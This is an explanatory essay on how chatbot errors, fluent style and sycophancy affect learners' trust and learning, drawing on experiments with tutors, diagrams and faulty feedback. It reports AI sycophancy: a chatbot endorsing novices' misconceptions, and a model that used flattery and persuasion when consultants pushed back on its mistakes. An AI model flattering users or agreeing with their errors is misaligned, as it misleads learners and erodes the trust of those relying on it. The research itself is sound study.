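Style affects how much people believe. In a 2026 experiment, communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands compared chatbots that differed in fluency and accuracy. Users rated an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers, according to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*. But the equal ratings don't prove that users missed the errors, because they could have noticed a mistake and still preferred the chatbot that explained more.

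Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar found that people were less sceptical of a more conversational chatbot, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong" (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) found that a warm tone made people agree more with incorrect answers. These results matter for tutoring products, which have good reasons to sound patient and encouraging.

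The effect is worse when the chatbot agrees with a learner's mistake. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo (2025) had 24 novices fix faulty programs with help from two versions of a chatbot. One flattered users and endorsed their misconceptions, while the other corrected them. Unhelpful over-reliance made up 47.4% of interactions with the flattering version and 3% with the other. Task performance improved significantly only with the version that corrected people. Yet 71% of users didn't notice the flattery. Users rated the two versions equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, so a company relying on those ratings could not have identified the better tutor.

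#### Warnings and shorter answers

In an experiment with 419 people, *Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) found that a warning made readers rate false answers as less accurate but did not lower their ratings of true ones. A warning should work this way, because suspicion also led the engineering students to reject some correct answers.

A later study, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), changed how the chatbot wrote. Shorter replies helped learners detect errors that involved faulty logic, but didn't lead them to consult other resources more often. When the chatbot expressed uncertainty in every reply, learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. Learners can't tell which replies are doubtful if the chatbot hedges all of them, so those who become cautious will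 discard good explanations along with bad ones. Hedging only when the chatbot was likely to be wrong would make better use of models' ability to predict their own errors, which researchers have measured on multiple-choice questions.

Tools for checking answers help some people more than others. McVerry reports that verification options can restore some of the scepticism that a chatty style removes. But Yazan and colleagues found that people kept relying on the chatbot even when they had fact-checking tools. Whether people checked depended mostly on the person, with some always checking and others never doing so. Those who consulted additional AI sources tended to be more accurate, perhaps partly because careful people are more likely to look for a second opinion.

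Challenging the chatbot is a less reliable check. Axios describes a Harvard study in which consultants tried to expose mistakes in a model's output. The more they pushed back, the more the model used persuasion techniques such as flattery. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* points out that when a chatbot instead apologises and changes its answer, a student can't tell whether it has corrected a mistake or is only being agreeable.

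### Pictures and worked solutions

The idea that pictures make claims more believable rests partly on a study that other researchers couldn't reproduce. In 2014 Aner Tal and Brian Wansink reported that people were more likely to believe a drug worked if the text came with a simple chart, even though the chart added almost no information. Pierre Dragicevic and Yvonne Jansen published four replications in 2018, in which text with a chart was no more persuasive than text alone, and sometimes less. The chart did seem to help people understand the figures slightly better.

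The replications deserve more weight because there were four of them and they agree that the chart had no clear persuasive effect. A wrong diagram could still do harm, because if a chart helps readers take in a correct figure, it may also help them take in a false one. A simple medical chart also differs from a labelled diagram of the heart, where the picture itself contains the information. A pupil might forget a sentence that wrongly says the aorta leaves the right ventricle, but may copy a diagram with that error into an exercise book and revise from it.

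Researchers who build diagram tools often assume that errors mislead learners. Kukreja and colleagues write that a diagram with a wrong label "teaches a child something false", but neither their study nor the other diagram studies described above measured what pupils learned. Researchers could test this directly by giving one group a false claim as a sentence and another group the same claim as an AI-made diagram, then comparing what each group believed a week later. A third group with a correct diagram would show how much of the difference came from the error.

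The evidence on written solutions is somewhat better. Deutsch and Oca describe an earlier study of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions from Stack Overflow. More than half of the answers were wrong, and participants missed the errors in nearly 40% of cases. They often preferred the chatbot's explanations to correct human ones for their clarity and professional tone. This shows that a polished solution can hide a mistake, but not that a step-by-step solution persuades people more than a bare answer, because steps also give a knowledgeable reader more places to find the fault.

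### Errors that later lessons build on

*The Yes-Bot Problem* (Mishra, 2025) describes how one early error could grow over a conversation. A pupil says something wrong, the chatbot agrees, the pupil builds on the error, and the chatbot elaborates further. The pupils who most need help are the least able to notice. Mishra argues this rather than measuring it, but other studies support parts of the argument. Novices in Bo's study kept more of their misconceptions when the chatbot flattered them, and Fan and colleagues found that some false references reappear in a model's later answers.

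An error can affect later learning more in some school subjects than in others. A pupil who learns the wrong date for the discovery of penicillin will get little else wrong as a result, but one who learns that dividing a fraction means dividing each term separately will make mistakes in every later topic that uses algebraic fractions.

The experiments on faulty tutors mostly cover one session or a short set of problems, so they can't show how long learners go on believing a false rule. They might believe it for years if nobody contradicts it, or a teacher might soon correct it. Steinbach and colleagues, whose experiment with faulty feedback appears below, call for research on long-term effects.

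Researchers already have some of the tools to study how errors affect learners. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) measured whether pupils in UK classrooms corrected a mistake, resolved the misconception behind it and carried the knowledge into the next unit of study. Human tutors supervised messages drafted by LearnLM, Google's model for teaching. Only 5 of the 3,617 drafts contained factual errors, far too few to measure the effect of an error on the next unit. An experiment would have to plant errors, and researchers would be obliged to correct them afterwards.

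### Learning from a tutor that is often wrong

Errors don't always prevent learning, and some experiments suggest they can even prompt it. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 learners on an online maths platform to four groups. Three groups received feedback written by a language model on twelve problems. The feedback contained errors in none of the cases for one group, half for another and all for the third. The fourth group received no feedback. Everyone took a test before and after each lesson.

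Learners improved significantly whether their feedback was always correct or always wrong, and both groups improved more than learners who had no feedback. Those whose feedback was always wrong also spent more time on the problems and reported more confusion than those without feedback. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the mistakes and so thought harder about the material.

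Steinbach and colleagues report no significant gain for the group whose feedback was wrong half of the time, which is harder to explain. This doesn't prove that the group learned less than the others, but mixed feedback may be harder to deal with than feedback that is always wrong, because learners have to judge each hint instead of soon learning to distrust them all. Current chatbots make far fewer errors than that on ordinary school questions, so pupils have even less reason to be suspicious. The result for constant errors is therefore a poor guide to the effect of rare ones.

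The experiment is also limited by its test, which had only two questions per lesson, the same ones before and after. Improvement on them is weaker evidence of understanding than success on a new problem would be. Prior knowledge helped learners recognise faulty feedback as inaccurate, but it made no detectable difference to how much they learned. In the statistics experiment, by contrast, beginners lost more than others, although that finding was about practice problems.

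In *Math Education with Large Language Models*, Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) had participants practise high-school maths problems with different kinds of help and then answer new but similar questions without any. Some participants saw explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. They learned more than those who saw only the correct answer, but less than those who saw correct explanations.

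How much an error harms a learner probably depends a great deal on whether the method was sound. Suppose a pupil asks for 15% of 80. If the chatbot tells the pupil to multiply 80 by 0.15 but gives the answer as 14 instead of 12, the pupil can still use the method on the next problem. A pupil who is told to divide 80 by 15 learns a method that will fail almost every time. Kumar and colleagues conclude only that certain types of error may do less harm than people had thought, and their result shouldn't reassure anyone about wrong methods.

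*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) makes a similar distinction for feedback on statistics exams. In one case, the model's feedback on a question about dog and cat owners mentioned birds and fishes. A student is likely to notice that, and may lose a few minutes wondering what it means. The researchers were more concerned about convincing but wrong explanations of a concept, which students may absorb without noticing. They also suggest that spotting an error could strengthen learning. They assumed these effects and didn't test them, but both fit Li and colleagues' finding that undetected errors did the harm.

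#### Wrong answers in Turkish classrooms

A large field experiment shows that the effect of errors can be hard to separate from the effect of easy help. In the study, published in 2025, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave Turkish high-school pupils a chatbot to use while practising maths. The chatbot used an older model and often gave wrong answers. Pupils who used it solved 48% more practice problems correctly than pupils without a chatbot, but scored 17% worse on a later test taken without it. A third group, whose chatbot gave hints without revealing the answer, solved 127% more practice problems than the pupils without a chatbot.

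The chatbot's errors must have lowered pupils' practice scores somewhat, but its correct answers raised them by more. The lower test score is not good evidence that pupils learned falsehoods, because copying a correct answer gives no more practice than copying a wrong one. A chatbot that made no errors could have caused the same drop. The difference in practice scores between the two versions of the chatbot doesn't isolate the effect of errors either, because the versions also gave different kinds of help.

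#### Errors as a lesson

Some researchers plant errors so that pupils will learn to look for them. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026), children wrote instructions for their own chatbots and then tested them. If the instructions were vague or inconsistent, or lacked clear limits, the software rewrote the chatbot's replies to be fluent but wrong. Once the instructions improved, the false replies stopped. Unlike most pupils who ask an ordinary chatbot for homework help, these children had a reason to look for mistakes and a way to get rid of them.

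One drawback of the experiment's design is that the children who wrote the weakest instructions saw the most errors. It could also teach children that a well-written prompt prevents false answers, but even a perfect prompt can't supply a fact the model doesn't have. The benefit depends on the children finding out which replies were false, so the case that errors can help learners is strongest when a teacher or a test reveals the mistake and weakest when a pupil studies alone.

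### When errors become rare

Axios suggests that people might stop fact-checking AI altogether if it is right often enough. It also describes a March 2026 paper that found service workers left AI-generated content unchecked mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

In a hypothetical example, an old model makes 100 errors and readers catch 60 of them, so 40 go unnoticed. A new model makes only 50 errors, but readers check less carefully and catch 5, so 45 go unnoticed.

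| Per 1,000 answers | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 100 | 50 |
| Share that readers catch | 60% | 10% |
| Wrong answers caught | 60 | 5 |
| Wrong answers missed | 40 | 45 |

The newer model is twice as accurate, yet readers miss five more errors. To miss fewer than 40, they would have to keep catching more than 20% of the errors.

Readers can miss more errors with the newer model than with the older one only if they were good at checking in the first place. If they catch 15% of errors, as in the statistics experiment, they miss 85 of the older model's 100. The newer model makes only 50 errors, so they are better off with it even if they never check anything. If they catch 92%, as the engineering students did, they miss only 8 of the older model's errors, and they would miss more than 8 of the newer model's if the share they caught fell below 84%.

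Complacency is therefore a greater danger for teachers who check worksheets than for beginners who study alone. Beginners miss most errors anyway, so they get almost the full benefit when the error rate falls. The same is true of the people in Yazan and colleagues' experiment who never checked. But a teacher who stops reading closely removes a check that protects a whole class. The Kentucky school agenda with "Venecky" on its map reached pupils even though its errors were easy to see.

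The errors that remain may also be harder to catch. As models stop making obvious mistakes, a larger share of their errors will be in details that sound right, and students already report that errors are harder to detect in complex subjects. Readers could then catch a smaller share of errors even if they check as carefully as before. In the UK classroom trial, tutors kept supervising LearnLM's messages even though only about one in 700 contained a factual error. They might not stay as attentive after a year of nearly perfect messages. A school could test this by occasionally inserting a known error and removing it before it reached a pupil.
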